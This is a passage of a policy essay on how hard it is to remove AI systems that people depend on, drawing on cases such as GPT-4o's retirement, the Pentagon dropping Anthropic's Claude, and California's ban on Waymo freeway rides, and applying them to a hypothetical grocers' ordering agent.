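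OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular AI model, twice within about six months, with opposite results. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were furious. Some relied on it for their writing, and others had come to treat it as a friend. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

Olson's theory would not predict this, because GPT-4o's users were scattered and unorganised. But each of them felt the loss strongly, and complaining online took almost no effort. They were also threatening to cancel subscriptions, so even a single complaint gave OpenAI some reason to respond.

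On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

Waiting made removal easier here, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. OpenAI gave notice, most people moved to newer models, and too few still cared about the old one to change the decision. The same could happen with a grocers' ordering agent if good rivals kept appearing. But OpenAI was only replacing one of its models with another, so its users could still use ChatGPT after the old model was gone.

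### Removing Claude from defence work

The US military's dependence on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was closer to the kind that should worry a government. Claude was the first model of its type on the Pentagon's classified networks, and for a time the department relied on it alone. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use it for all lawful purposes.

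From the start, the Pentagon's plans to drop Anthropic had to allow for its dependence on the company. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who, while threatening to cut Anthropic off, conceded that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". On February 27 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Yet the government couldn't do without the company immediately, even though it had called Anthropic a security risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

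Some people inside and outside the department expected a hard transition. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). StratNews Global reported that some military users delayed switching and others prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, predicted minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other models, according to MeriTalk.

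Michael was closer to the truth. On September 10 he said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had overrun its six-month limit by weeks rather than a year. On September 25 an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

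Rivals made this possible. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified network within hours of the blacklisting. By May, the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with eight companies. Michael says that many users prefer the new models, but he led the negotiations with Anthropic and has an interest in saying so. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the old and new models do the work.

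Dependence also helped to cause the removal. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) describes how shocked defence leaders were to discover how much they relied on one company. Michael later said that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Theories of lock-in tend to overlook that a powerful customer may give up a good deal to end its dependence on a supplier.

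The grocers would find it harder to do the same. The Pentagon has an enormous budget and can order its staff to change software, while a thousand independent shops would each have to decide to switch and pay for it. The Pentagon also replaced one model with several others, and its reliance on AI in general has probably grown. Ordering it to do the same work without any AI would be a far bigger step than replacing a model.

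### California's freeway ban

California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways six days after an incident in which nobody was hurt. On November 5, 2026, three of the cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

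Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt of the year. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Very few people depended on the Waymo freeway rides that California stopped. Waymo had offered them to the public for only about a year, in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Passengers could still take a Waymo by a slower route or call a human driver. Fortune reported that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Banning those too would have upset many more people, and California did not do so.

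The regulator also already had legal power over Waymo, which needs a permit to carry passengers without a driver. The department could change that permit without asking a legislature or buying anyone out. An operator of purchasing agents generally needs no such permit, so even if the grocers' agents were as easy to do without as a freeway ride, officials might spend months working out who had the authority to stop them.

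### Getting rid of agents altogether

None of these cases involved abolition. The Pentagon and OpenAI replaced one AI model with others, California halted part of a service, and the two outages were accidents. These cases can't show how a government would fare if it tried to make people do a job they had forgotten how to do.

Governments have abolished widely used technologies, but usually after a substitute was available. Even then, abolition can be slow. In 1973, US regulators ordered oil companies to start reducing the lead in petrol, but the final ban for road vehicles did not come until 1996. Unleaded petrol was available throughout and nobody had to give up driving, but millions of older cars had engines designed for lead, and companies that made or used the additive fought the rules in court.

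Dependence therefore makes abolition politically difficult in nearly every case, and a halt difficult if it lasts longer than people's stocks and stopgaps. Dependence is much less of an obstacle to replacement, as long as rivals have spare capacity and don't share the fault. In the grocers' case, a government could probably replace a bad operator within months. But if the harm came from the way all the agents trade with each other, a new operator would behave like the old one, and officials would have to choose between changing the agents' rules and bringing back human buyers.

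Businesses wouldn't have to bring back human workers everywhere at once. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. A government could likewise take agents out of the market for milk and bread first and let them keep ordering everything else, while shops hired a few people and dairies reopened their telephone lines.
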